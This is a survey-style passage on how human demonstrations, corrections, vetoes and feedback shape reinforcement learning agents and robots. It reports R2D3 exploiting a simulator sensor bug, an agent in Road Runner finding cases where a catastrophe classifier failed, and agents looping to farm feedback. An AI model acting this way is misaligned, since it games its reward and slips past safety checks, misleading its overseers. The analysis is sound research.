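max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_H)

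Here a_H is the action the human took, the maximum is over all actions, and the margin m(a) is zero for the human's action and positive for every other. If the margin is 0.5, the human's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative has a value of 1.8, the loss is 1.8 + 0.5 − 2.0 = 0.3. It reaches zero only when every alternative is valued at least 0.5 below the human's action. This holds down the values of untried actions. Once the agent starts acting, DQfD keeps all the human steps in its data. It samples steps with large prediction errors more often and gives human steps a priority bonus, so the share of human steps in the batch changes during training.

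Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with a similar agent that had no demonstrations. DQfD scored higher over the first million steps in 41 of 42 Atari games, and the other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. In these games, demonstrations mostly gave the agent a head start rather than making an impossible task possible. A head start is valuable when poor early performance has serious consequences. DQfD also beat the best human demonstration in 14 of the games.

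*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simpler method, RLPD. It has no training phase before the agent acts and no term that rewards imitation. Half of every batch comes from the stored data and half from the agent's own experience. To keep the agent from overvaluing actions, RLPD uses layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network and so limits how high its value estimates can go.

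One test of RLPD used three sparse-reward tasks for a simulated robot hand: spinning a pen, opening a door and moving a ball. With only 22 human demonstrations, RLPD did better than earlier methods. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of the tasks. An experimenter who had tested only that version might have concluded that 22 demonstrations were too few. The minimum number depends on both the task and the learning method, so a better method can lower it without any more human work.

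Ball and colleagues also tested the common alternative of loading the stored data into the agent's ordinary buffer. The buffer then starts with only stored data, whose share shrinks as the agent adds its own experience. With a few human demonstrations, this was less stable than drawing a fixed half of each batch from the stored data, and the agent explored less well in the pen task. With a large amount of mediocre data, the agent improved at first and then struggled, probably because each batch contained too few of its own recent steps.

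DeepMind's R2D3, from *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, also stores demonstrations and the agent's own experience in separate buffers, but the designer sets the demo ratio, which is the share of training samples drawn from demonstrations. Its network has a memory, so it can use what the agent saw earlier in an episode.

| Method | Human share of each batch | Trains before the agent acts? | Extra loss for departing from the human's action? |
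|---|---|---|---|
| DQfD | Changes with prediction errors, with a bonus for human steps | Yes | Yes |
| R2D3 | Set by the designer, with the best results at 1/256 on most tasks | No | No |
| RLPD | 1/2 | No | No |

### Eight tasks, with and without demonstrations

The 2019 R2D3 study gives some of the clearest evidence that demonstrations can be necessary. Its eight tasks take place in a simulated 3D world, where the agent sees only what is in front of it and has 46 actions. In one task, Baseball, the agent must find a bat, pick it up, knock a ball off a tall stand, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and walk through to collect an apple, which is the only reward. Colours and positions change in every episode, so repeating a recorded sequence of actions does not work.

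Three people together recorded 100 demonstrations for each task. The researchers trained each type of agent for at least 10 billion steps per task, with five runs from different random starting points. Without demonstrations (a demo ratio of zero), the agent earned no positive reward on any task. R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and matched or beat the average human score on four. Behaviour cloning on the same demonstrations learned none of the eight.

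The researchers' version of DQfD, which was R2D3 without a memory, didn't either. As with layer normalisation in RLPD, a change to the network determined whether the same recordings were useful. The count of six slightly overstates the result, because it includes a task that only one of the five runs learned.

The demonstrations changed how the agents explored long before the agents earned any reward. In Baseball, after half a billion steps, no agent had earned any reward in 200 test episodes. But the R2D3 agents were already picking up the bat, while the agents without demonstrations rarely touched it and did so even less as training went on. By 4 billion steps, three of the five R2D3 agents were collecting the apple in almost every episode. In another task, where the agent must push a block of the right colour onto a sensor, R2D3 agents moved the blocks much more than the others did, billions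 of steps before they could solve the task reliably.

### A small share of each batch

The researchers then varied the demo ratio while keeping the 100 demonstrations fixed. They trained 120 agents, five for each combination of four ratios and the six learnable tasks. A run counted as a success if the agent collected the apple in at least 75% of its last 25 episodes. Overall, lower ratios consistently did better. A ratio of 1/256 was best on four of the tasks, and all four ratios worked about equally well on the other two.

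At a ratio of 1/256, human sequences made up about 0.4% of the training batches. Each batch held 32 short sequences of steps, so on average one batch in eight contained a human sequence. The average Baseball demonstration lasted 492 frames, and each action covered two frames, so 100 demonstrations contained about 24,600 actions, or 0.00025% of the agent's 10 billion steps. The human share of the training batches was therefore about 1,600 times as high as the human share of the collected experience. If the game ran at 30 frames per second, the people would have spent less than half an hour playing.

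This study avoids one problem with the RLGame tournament, in which the number of human games and their density fell together. It kept the number of demonstrations the same and changed only their share of training. Success was zero when that share was zero, rose when the share was very small, and fell as it increased further.

Giving demonstrations more weight can hurt for at least two reasons. The first, which the researchers suspected, is memorisation. A network that sees the same hundred Baseball rooms too often can learn to recognise them instead of learning to find a bat in a new one. The second is that each human sequence replaces one of the agent's own, and only the agent's experience shows what happens after its typical mistakes or how much reward an overvalued action actually brings. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by varying the number of demonstrations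 as well as the ratio. If memorisation is the problem, a higher ratio should do less harm when the set of demonstrations is larger and more varied.

RLPD seems to contradict these results, since it works well with half of each batch coming from stored data. Ball and colleagues found that its performance was not very sensitive to this share. Lowering it to a quarter gave slightly better final results on a walking task, but made learning slower and less consistent when rewards were sparse. Using only stored data did not work. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), varying the share of demonstrations between 30%, 50% and 70% also made no significant difference, although the demonstrations came from trained agents and the test scenario was simple.

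The tasks probably explain much of the difference. R2D3 faced a new scene in every episode, saw it from a limited viewpoint, and trained for billions of steps. At any fixed ratio, a longer run repeats each human step more often. RLPD's runs were far shorter (300,000 steps in its maze tasks), and it had stronger protection against bad value estimates. No single demo ratio is therefore best for every task, and one that suits a short robot experiment may be hundreds of times too high for a long run in a varied world. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises fixed ratios because some stored steps are redundant at a given stage of training while others are vital. It proposes choosing the steps that would help the current policy most.

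### Success by a route nobody recorded

In one of the eight tasks, a door stays open only while an object touches a sensor on the wall. The demonstrators stacked two blocks so that the upper one rested against the sensor. R2D3 learned to press a block against the sensor in a way that kept it on after the block was gone. None of the demonstrators had used this bug in the simulated world, and the agent scored better than they did.

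R2D3's loss has no term for imitating the human. The demonstrations bring the agent to the region where rewards are, and from then on it keeps whatever behaviour earns the most. Salimans and Chen's agent was also free to depart from its demonstrations, and it beat its demonstrator partly by waiting for a key to reappear, a feature of Montezuma's Revenge that Salimans and Chen had not known about. The reward did not distinguish this legitimate discovery from the sensor error in the stacking task. More demonstrations of stacking would not change which behaviour the reward favours, but the agent learned to stack the blocks after the researchers repaired the bug.

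A designer who wants an agent to do a task the way the human does, as well as achieve its result, needs something that keeps pulling the agent back to the human's behavior. DQfD's margin loss does this to some extent in the recorded states. A cloned policy can also do it throughout training.

### How many demonstrations, and how good

R2D3 at first failed completely on Throw Across, a task in which the agent must throw one object over a gap and carry another around it. The researchers suspected that the network's memory was inadequate. But only 54% of the demonstrations for this task had succeeded, so they collected 30 more, for a total of 130. Every run then solved the task, so memory was clearly not the only obstacle. This looks like a threshold in the number of demonstrations, although the new ones may also have been better than the old ones, and the comparison covers only two amounts.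 An agent that scores zero can therefore need only a short session of additional recordings to succeed.

Robot studies from 2026 suggest that a demonstration can be useful without completing the task. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset gave two sets of demonstrations in a simulated copy of the robot's workspace, one complete and one that stopped before reaching the goal. One person produced both sets in a single 60-minute session, and the partial set took fewer attempts and less time. After reinforcement learning, the average success rate was between 83% and 100% with either set.

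This is plausible because an agent that can copy the first 15 of 20 moves from a person has only five left to find by chance. With four possible actions at each move, that takes about a thousand attempts. The study used only one operator, so it can't show how much the results depend on the person's skill.

A demonstration can speed up an agent's first success without speeding up reliable success. *ReSkill* (2026) compared robot agents with and without one demonstration. These agents improve by revising a written plan of the task after each failure, so they are only loosely comparable to the agents above. When building a tower, the agent with a demonstration first succeeded after 0.7 hours, compared with 3.6 hours without one. But it needed 4.5 hours to succeed on all eight practice layouts, slightly longer than the 4.2 hours needed without a demonstration. In block stacking, the demonstration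 did bring reliable success sooner, after 2.1 hours instead of 3.2.

When no reinforcement learning follows, the policy learns only from the recordings, and many more of them can be useful. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) found that increasing the number of demonstrations per task from 50 to 1,000 raised success rates by 24 to 28 percentage points for policies trained on many tasks at once. On four of the tasks, doubling the number from 500 to 1,000 still added 10 to 13 points for these shared policies, but less than four for policies trained on a single task, which had less to learn.

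More recordings do not always help. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) tested three imitation methods on five simulated tasks and found that success often did not rise steadily with the number of demonstrations, and sometimes fell. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study with a low-cost robot arm, one method's odds of success nearly quadrupled with each doubling of the data, while two others peaked at 50 demonstrations. One of these, Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 25 of 50 trials with 50 demonstrations but in only 6 of 30 with 100. Most of that drop came from a single training run that failed all 20 of its trials, so bad luck in training may explain it better than harm from the extra data. Trimming the recordings had a much clearer effect. When Diffusion Policy learned from untrimmed recordings, it succeeded in 3 of 110 trials across all amounts of data.

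Better demonstrations can be worth the extra time people spend giving them. *FOMI* (2026) compared demonstrations that people gave by operating the robot remotely with demonstrations they recorded without a robot. Recording without a robot was more than twice as fast. The collection times below are based on the study's average speeds.

| Demonstrations per task | Collection time | Average success |
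|---|---|---|
| 25 without the robot | 14 minutes | 42.0% |
| 50 without the robot | 28 minutes | 59.1% |
| 100 without the robot | 56 minutes | 78.4% |
| 25 with the robot | 30 minutes | 70.5% |

Recording 25 demonstrations on the real robot took about half an hour, as did recording 50 without it. The 25 worked better, possibly because they matched what the robot would later see and how it would move, so the number of demonstrations alone was a poor measure of their value. However, several people could record demonstrations at the same time when they didn't need the robot.

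### Worked examples for language models

Language models go through a similar sequence. Supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning applied to text, trains a model to reproduce worked examples, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own correct attempts. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this order is common practice, and the examples are essential when the model cannot produce enough correct attempts by itself.

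The number of examples is a poor measure of human effort here, because people often did not write them. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, explains that collecting expert examples by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often take them from a stronger model or from successful attempts by the model they are training.

Variety seems to matter at least as much as quantity. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), a model trained on varied examples without repetition scored 5% lower than one trained on repeated examples, but 5.94% higher after both had gone through reinforcement learning. A developer who chose between the two sets of examples by the scores before reinforcement learning would have picked the worse one. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised training could compete with reinforcement learning on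 its tests when the prompts were diverse and the examples included the reasoning as well as the answer.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) varied the number of solutions per mathematics problem. With one solution per problem, reinforcement learning gave more correct answers on the first attempt than supervised training did. With an average of 23, supervised training followed by reinforcement learning gave the most. But when the model had 8 or 32 attempts and needed only one to be correct, supervised training on the many solutions did best alone, and adding reinforcement learning made the results worse. The varied solutions probably showed the model approaches that it would rarely have found on its own.

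## Takeovers, corrections and vetoes during training

A demonstration covers only the situations the demonstrator got into, and a learning agent soon gets into others. A person who watches the training can help in those situations as they arise, either by taking the controls or by blocking a bad action. This takes more of the person's time than recording 20 demonstrations, because they have to be there for the whole run.

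### Why a cloned policy drifts

Suppose a person records themselves driving along the middle of a lane, and behaviour cloning fits a policy to the recording. The policy copies them well but not perfectly, and it eventually steers slightly too far to the left. The car is now closer to the edge than the person ever was, so the recording has no example of what to do there. The policy's next action is more likely to be wrong, and another error takes the car even further from the data. Measuring the policy's error on the recording doesn't reveal this problem, because the recording contains only states the person reached by driving well.

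Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classic analysis of this problem. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the chance of an error at each step while the policy is still in familiar states. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first error. An error at the first step then spoils T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

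ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

This is of order εT². If the policy could recover from each error within a few steps, the total would only be of order εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT² is 10 and εT is 0.1. (The exact sum without recovery is about 5, because "order" ignores constant factors.) The policy has a 9.5% chance of making any error during the task in both cases, so the difference comes from how much each error adds to the total.

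Ross and his co-authors proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", that collects human actions in the states the agent reaches:

1. A person records demonstrations, and behaviour cloning fits a policy to them.
2. The policy acts, and the program saves the states it visits.
3. The person labels each of these states with the action they would have taken.
4. The program adds the labelled states to the data, trains a new policy on all of it and returns to step 2.

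After a few rounds, the data includes the edge of the lane and the way back to the middle. The bound falls to order εT if the person could recover quickly from the agent's errors, but labels cannot help if one error sends the car off a cliff. It is also harder to keep ε small, because it now measures errors in the states the agent visits, not just those the person would visit.

People find labelling awkward because they have to choose a steering angle without feeling how the car responds. In *HG-DAgger* (2019), Kelly and colleagues introduced human-gated DAgger, in which the agent drives until the person decides it is in trouble. The person then takes over, drives back to safety and returns control, and only the person's actions are added to the training data. This is much less work than labelling every state, but the data depends on the person's judgement of when to step in.

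*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the old bound makes plain cloning look worse than it is. The bound holds ε fixed as T grows, but a longer demonstration also contains more steps to learn from. With n demonstrations of T steps each, ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(nT), so εT² grows only in proportion to T/n, the linear growth that had seemed to need DAgger. If the total reward has a fixed maximum, such as 1 for finishing the task, the number of demonstrations needed may not depend on the task's length.

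These results assume that cloning uses the −log π(a|s) loss and that the demonstrator follows one fixed rule that the network can represent. Under the same assumptions, Foster and his co-authors proved that labels for the states the agent itself visits are not guaranteed to improve on cloning. Experiments on particular tasks are therefore needed to find out whether corrections are worth a person's time.

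### A training run with a person at the controls

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, provide some of the strongest evidence for corrections. Their system, HIL-SERL, uses corrections for reinforcement learning and not only for imitation. When a robot arm learns to insert a memory card into a computer's motherboard, training proceeds as follows:

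1. An operator steers the arm with a 3D mouse to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to recognise success from the camera images, and from then on it supplies a sparse reward.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot attempts the task with its current policy and saves its own steps in a separate buffer.
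4. When the robot gets stuck or is about to reach a state it can't recover from, the operator takes over, corrects it and lets go. These human steps go into both buffers.
5. Meanwhile, the learning program draws half of each batch from each buffer, as in RLPD. It updates the value estimates, shifts the policy towards actions with higher values and regularly sends the new policy to the robot.

Steps 3 to 5 run at the same time until the policy stops improving. A correction helps by moving the robot to a state from which it can succeed. As in RLPD and R2D3, the loss has no term that rewards copying the human, so if the robot finds a quicker way to insert the card, discounting gives that way a higher value and the policy learns it.

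Every robot in the study succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the longest took six. The table compares results on some of these tasks with those from imitation learning. For the first three tasks, the imitation method was human-gated DAgger with the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. For the last two, it was behaviour cloning on 200 and 50 demonstrations respectively.

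| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

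Imitation succeeded in 49.7% of trials across all the tasks. The HIL-SERL robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation.

Luo and colleagues then reduced the human input on three of the tasks. With no demonstrations and no corrections, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of trials with the memory card, 100% with the pan and 0% with the dashboard, which it had learned perfectly with corrections. Human effort wasn't equal in this comparison. But the 180 extra demonstrations would take half an hour to record, at about ten seconds each, and they didn't make up for the lack of corrections on the dashboard task.

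Not every task needed corrections, however. The Jenga robot learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, because the whip moves too fast for a person to correct. Corrections mattered most in tasks where the robot has to keep adjusting to what it sees, so small errors lead to many different situations. Luo and colleagues compared runs with and without corrections but did not vary the number of corrections, so their results do not show how few would be enough.

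In experiments by Luo and colleagues, operators gave long corrections at first and shorter ones later, and the intervention rate fell to 0% by the end of training. With human-gated DAgger, the rate did not fall steadily. Robots learned faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long periods and finishing the task for the robot, because this makes the value estimates too high and training unstable. This probably happens because the reward for the operator's success also raises the value of the states just before the takeover, which the robot cannot yet handle.

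### Learning more from each correction

HIL-SERL treats all human steps alike, although some are more useful than others. *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) selects steps by their effect on the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are. A step that cuts entropy sharply can make the policy settle on one action too early, while a step with almost no effect on entropy teaches it little. E2HiL leaves both kinds out of the policy update. Across ten real-robot tasks, it raised success by 24.9% and reduced human interventions by 9.3% compared with earlier methods.

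Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, observed that people are consistent in some parts of a task and erratic in others. An operator who hangs a decorative knot on a hook picks it up in much the same way every time, but fumbles differently each time near the hook. Their method, SiLRI, fits a model to the human actions that gives both an average action β(s) and a spread for each state. It then trains the policy to reduce

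[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) × ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] ÷ [λ(s) + 1]

The first term rewards actions with high estimated value, and the second penalises distance from the average human action. The second term's weight, λ(s), grows when the policy's distance from that average exceeds a limit set by the spread of human actions, and shrinks otherwise. If λ is 3, imitation has three quarters of the total weight. In training, λ typically rose above 1 early and later settled near 0.3, which gives imitation less than a quarter.

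SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. It hung the knot in every test, while HIL-SERL never did in a workspace larger than those in earlier studies. Human-gated DAgger, an imitation method, did well for the first ten minutes on most tasks, but its success on the knot-hanging task fell to 40% as it trained on more clumsy corrections. Imitation can therefore work better than reinforcement learning when human help is limited, but fall behind as the amount of help grows.

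Another approach keeps what the demonstrations have already taught. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) clones a policy from 20 demonstrations, freezes it and trains a second network to adjust its actions. If the cloned policy would move the arm 4 mm to the right and the operator moves it 1 mm to the right, the second network learns an adjustment of −3 mm. Res-HIL also subtracts a penalty from the reward for the robot's last few steps before a takeover, with the largest penalty on the latest step. After ten minutes of training, it outperformed HIL-SERL on all five tasks tested. It also beat cloned policies trained on 100 demonstrations, which had taken 30 to 60 minutes to record.

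### Replacing the operator

All three of these methods still need someone to watch the robot. *UniIntervene* (2026) gives most of this job to a program. The program estimates V, the robot's progress towards success on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes a risk score from the last eight changes in V:

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

Here ΔVᵢ is the change in V i steps ago, i runs from 0 to 7, and 0.005 is the rise expected at each step. A network learns to predict R, and the program takes over when the prediction is zero or higher. If V has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps, R is about 0.02 and the program takes over. If V has reached 0.3 by rising 0.01 per step, R is about −0.02 and the robot carries on. After a takeover, the program finds a similar moment in earlier training runs and steers the robot towards the better state that followed it.

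Adding this program to HIL-SERL raised average success on five tasks from 81% to 88% and cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. The gain in success is only seven trials out of 100 and could be luck. The drop in human control is more convincing because it was nearly half or more on every task. But the 14.6% figure excludes any human control in the earlier runs that the program learned from.

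Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns when to step in while the robot is training. A scheduler chooses between the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, and a task-specific program that combines movements such as gripping and holding. Each call for assistance carries a small penalty, which encourages the scheduler to return control as the policy improves. People controlled 0.77% of the steps and the success rate was 89.67%, compared with 54.03% and 83.67% for HIL-SERL in the same experiments.

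The robot still needed about as much help as under HIL-SERL, but almost all of it came from software that contained knowledge of the task. Some form of assistance was in control for 56.04% of steps, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL, while a person was in control for only about 1%. When the researchers removed the task-specific program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested.

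Liu et al. built AutoSERL, which uses a single demonstration to intervene automatically. A window slides along the recorded path as the robot works. If the robot is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead of it, the system moves the robot to within 0.5 cm of the path. If the robot gets stuck near the target, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten of these interventions, the system stops intervening permanently.

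Liu et al. compared how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL had to train to succeed in 50 out of 50 tests. AutoSERL was as fast or faster on five of six tasks, although HIL-SERL had 20 demonstrations and a live operator. AutoSERL learned to hang up a spoon in 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL, but took eight minutes rather than six to learn to insert a USB plug. Stopping the interventions was important, because when the system kept intervening on a drawer-opening task, performance peaked and then declined. Liu et al. attribute the decline to the policy relying on corrections.

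These comparisons used fixed starting positions, which suit a method that follows one path. In the more varied tests in *UniIntervene++*, people had to control the robot for 14.29% of steps under AutoSERL. In one attempt, the gripper closed without grasping a ring, but AutoSERL still guided it along the rest of the path.

| Method | Source of savings | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| E2HiL | Skips unhelpful steps in policy updates | Demonstrate, watch and correct |
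| SiLRI | Imitates people mainly where they are consistent | Demonstrate, watch, correct and fix errors in the reward classifier |
| Res-HIL | Adjusts a frozen cloned policy | Give 20 demonstrations, watch and correct |
| UniIntervene | Detects stalls and recovers automatically | Take over in unsafe or unfamiliar situations |
| UniIntervene++ | Learns when to use automatic help | Demonstrate and take over for safety |
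| AutoSERL | Derives automatic help from one demonstration | Record it, mark two recovery points on it and label successes |

### When people step in, and how well

Developers often test these methods on simulated supervisors, which are cheaper than people but may behave differently. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, as they supervised a simulated arm training on three tasks with HIL-SERL's method. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, of which people controlled about 40,000. The researchers scored these steps using value estimates from a skilled reference agent they trained for each task.

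Just before participants took over, the robot's progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed, but its latest action was about as good as at other times. People seem to wait to see whether the robot will recover, whereas many simulated supervisors step in when its latest action is bad. A rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of human interventions in new data, compared with 45% for a rule based on the latest action. But only 17.5% of the interventions that the stalled-progress rule predicted took place.

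The corrections were often poor. Between 51.8% and 69.9% of each participant's corrective actions scored higher than the robot's own action would have. On average, a corrective action left the robot needing 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for actions in demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it was when the person stepped in.

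These scores may be somewhat harsh because they come from a reference agent with its own way of doing the task. A person setting up a grasp from the other side could lose points for a sound plan. The participants also had to work from two camera views with a 3D mouse. Even so, a method that copies every correction will copy many actions worse than the robot's own. A takeover seems to show that the robot is in trouble more reliably than it shows what the robot should do.

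Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat corrections as suggestions about where to explore. Their method adds a bonus to the estimated value of each corrective action but doesn't let it spread to earlier states. If the bonus spread, the robot would also assign higher value to the states that led to the takeover and learn to return to them. On three real-robot tasks, the method achieved success rates 10 to 50% higher than the alternatives, with almost 30% less human effort. On a harder task, putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack with two arms, it succeeded in half of its attempts. The best alternative never succeeded, although people had controlled 25.2% of its training steps, compared with 18.1% for the new method.

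Knowing when to hold back is also a skill. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every minor mistake slowed learning, much as near-constant correction did for some of the simulated arms in Harnack and colleagues' study. They wrote rules for their operators:

- Complete the task for the robot in the first three to five attempts.
- After that, if the robot goes badly off course, let it explore until time runs out.
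- If it goes wrong twice in the same place, step in earlier on the next attempt.
- After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

Operators could not follow these rules strictly, but the rules direct human effort to errors that the robot has shown it can't fix alone. The operator's skill also mattered less with some methods than others. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, a skilled operator needed 99 steps and an unskilled one 125. SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74% with both operators, while human-gated DAgger's averaged 63% and varied much more.

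### What a falling intervention rate means

A falling intervention rate, which researchers often present as evidence that the robot is improving, can also result from a change in the supervisor. The rate is roughly the share of steps on which the robot is in trouble, multiplied by the share of those steps on which the supervisor acts. If the robot is in trouble on 30% of steps and the supervisor acts on 90% of those, the rate is 27%. The rate falls to 9% if the robot improves until it is in trouble on only 10% of steps, but it also falls to 9% if the robot doesn't improve and a tired supervisor acts on only 30% of the steps where it is in trouble.

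Instructions, like fatigue, can reduce how often people intervene. Luo and colleagues' operators intervened often at first and deliberately cut back as the robots improved, so some of the fall in the intervention rate to 0% was planned. The robots' success in every test trial is better evidence that they had learned.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. In *UniIntervene*, people controlled 30.5% of HIL-SERL's steps on a whiteboard-wiping task. In *UniIntervene++*, which came from the same laboratory and used the same model of robot arm, they controlled 63.11% on a task of the same name. The final success rate was 85% both times, so about twice as much human control did not produce a better policy here, though details of the set-up may have differed.

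The success rate during training can overstate a robot's ability, because an attempt that a person rescues still ends in success. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by counting only attempts that the robot completed without help. UniIntervene++ regularly blocks its automatic helpers for a while and measures the robot's progress along the demonstrated path. It lengthens these unassisted periods after several good results and shortens them if the robot strays too far. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate in separate tests rose from 0% to 88%, which confirms that the robot needed less help because it had improved.

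The intervention rate also leaves out the time people spend watching. An operator who controls the robot for 10% of a two-hour run spends 12 minutes in control but has to pay attention for the full two hours. Cutting the rate to 1% saves less than 11 minutes of control, and the operator gets most of the two hours back only if they can safely leave the robot unattended.

### Vetoes and hard limits

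A robot can learn from dropping a memory card, but some mistakes are too serious to allow even once. A veto, as in the grid with lava pits, is a hard constraint that blocks a forbidden action however large the reward. A penalty in the reward or a soft pull towards human behaviour only makes the agent less likely to choose the action, and the agent may have to take it a few times before learning to avoid it.

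In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a classifier could take over from a person vetoing an agent's actions. They defined a catastrophe in each of three Atari games, such as the agent shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. A person watched the agent for about four hours and blocked every catastrophic action. A classifier then learned from these decisions and did the blocking for the rest of training.

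When catastrophes were easy to recognise, the system prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. An agent that received penalties instead did worse because, once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it saw few new examples of them, forgot what it had learned and began to cause them again. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more complex, the classifier reduced their number but could not prevent them all, since the agent found situations in which the classifier failed. An agent seeking reward tends to find such situations, because it becomes more likely to repeat a catastrophic action that earns a high reward and that the classifier doesn't block.

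Saunders and colleagues estimated that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour. The rarer dangerous actions are, the longer a person has to watch to collect enough examples of them, even though the person rarely has to intervene. Suppose a classifier needs 500 examples of dangerous actions, and a person takes a quarter of a second to check each action. If one action in 100 is dangerous, the person has to check 50,000 actions, which takes about three and a half hours. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, checking takes about 350 hours.

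If designers can describe a danger in advance, they can guard against it with rules instead of human examples. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) built a program called a shield from a formal safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. The shield checks each action and replaces any that could break the requirement. It protects only against dangers that the requirement and the model cover.

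Most of the robot systems in this section rely on simpler limits. HIL-SERL's low-level controller keeps the arm safe while it explores with random actions. SiLRI confines the gripper to a box, which measures 7 by 11 by 13 cm for the USB task. A person sets such a limit in a few minutes, and it then applies to every step of training.

These limits also make learning easier, because the robot has fewer places to explore. Zhao and colleagues report that tight limits are crucial for HIL-SERL, which has to learn the value of each region from its own experience. For SiLRI, they are mainly a safety measure, since imitation already keeps the robot near the human's path. Two studies could therefore report the same number of corrections even though one gave the robot much more help by setting tighter limits.

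A box cannot detect danger inside it, and learned monitors still struggle with subtle cases. *UniIntervene* tested a rival method that trains a classifier to predict failures from camera images. On the memory-card task, the classifier scored only 0.33 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that drops when a classifier misses failures or raises false alarms. A card that is almost in place looks much like one that is fully inserted. Tracking progress over several steps worked better, but it detects stalls, so it can miss a robot that makes steady progress until it breaks something.

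For this reason, both UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ let a person take over when the robot does something unsafe. Under UniIntervene++, these takeovers happened mostly early in training, when the policy was still immature. An operator who corrects stalls can step back gradually as the robot improves, because a missed stall wastes only a little time. But guarding against catastrophes means watching until something else can reliably do the job, even after hours without touching the controls.

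## Praise, criticism and advice: how often and when to give them

A person watching an agent train can also guide it without touching the controls, by judging its actions or suggesting the next one. Algorithms can interpret these judgements differently. For example, if a trainer presses "good" after a robot turns left, an algorithm can treat the press as a reward to collect, as a sign that turning left is better than what the robot usually does, or as evidence that left is the right action here. This interpretation affects how well the agent learns when feedback is rare or unreliable, or changes over time.

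### Feedback as reward

The simplest method is to add the feedback to the reward and let the agent maximise the total, but this can teach it to repeat a loop of actions. Suppose an agent is three steps from its goal, and the trainer gives +1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back. Walking straight to the goal earns about 3. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth about 50 with a discount factor γ of 0.99. A penalty for each step back would fix this, but people tend to praise more than they criticise. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020), 66% of trainers' judgements were positive.

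*TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) avoided the problem by having the agent ignore future rewards. The agent fits a model H(s, a) to the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. In the example, H is 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so the agent walks to the goal. Ignoring later rewards is reasonable because the trainer has already considered them. For example, a chess player who calls a move bad is judging where it leads, whereas the game gives no reward until the end.

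In Tetris, TAMER agents cleared more than 50 lines per game on average by their third game, learning about ten times as fast as the best agents without a trainer. The instructions in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gave trainers about ten minutes for practice and 15 for the real training.

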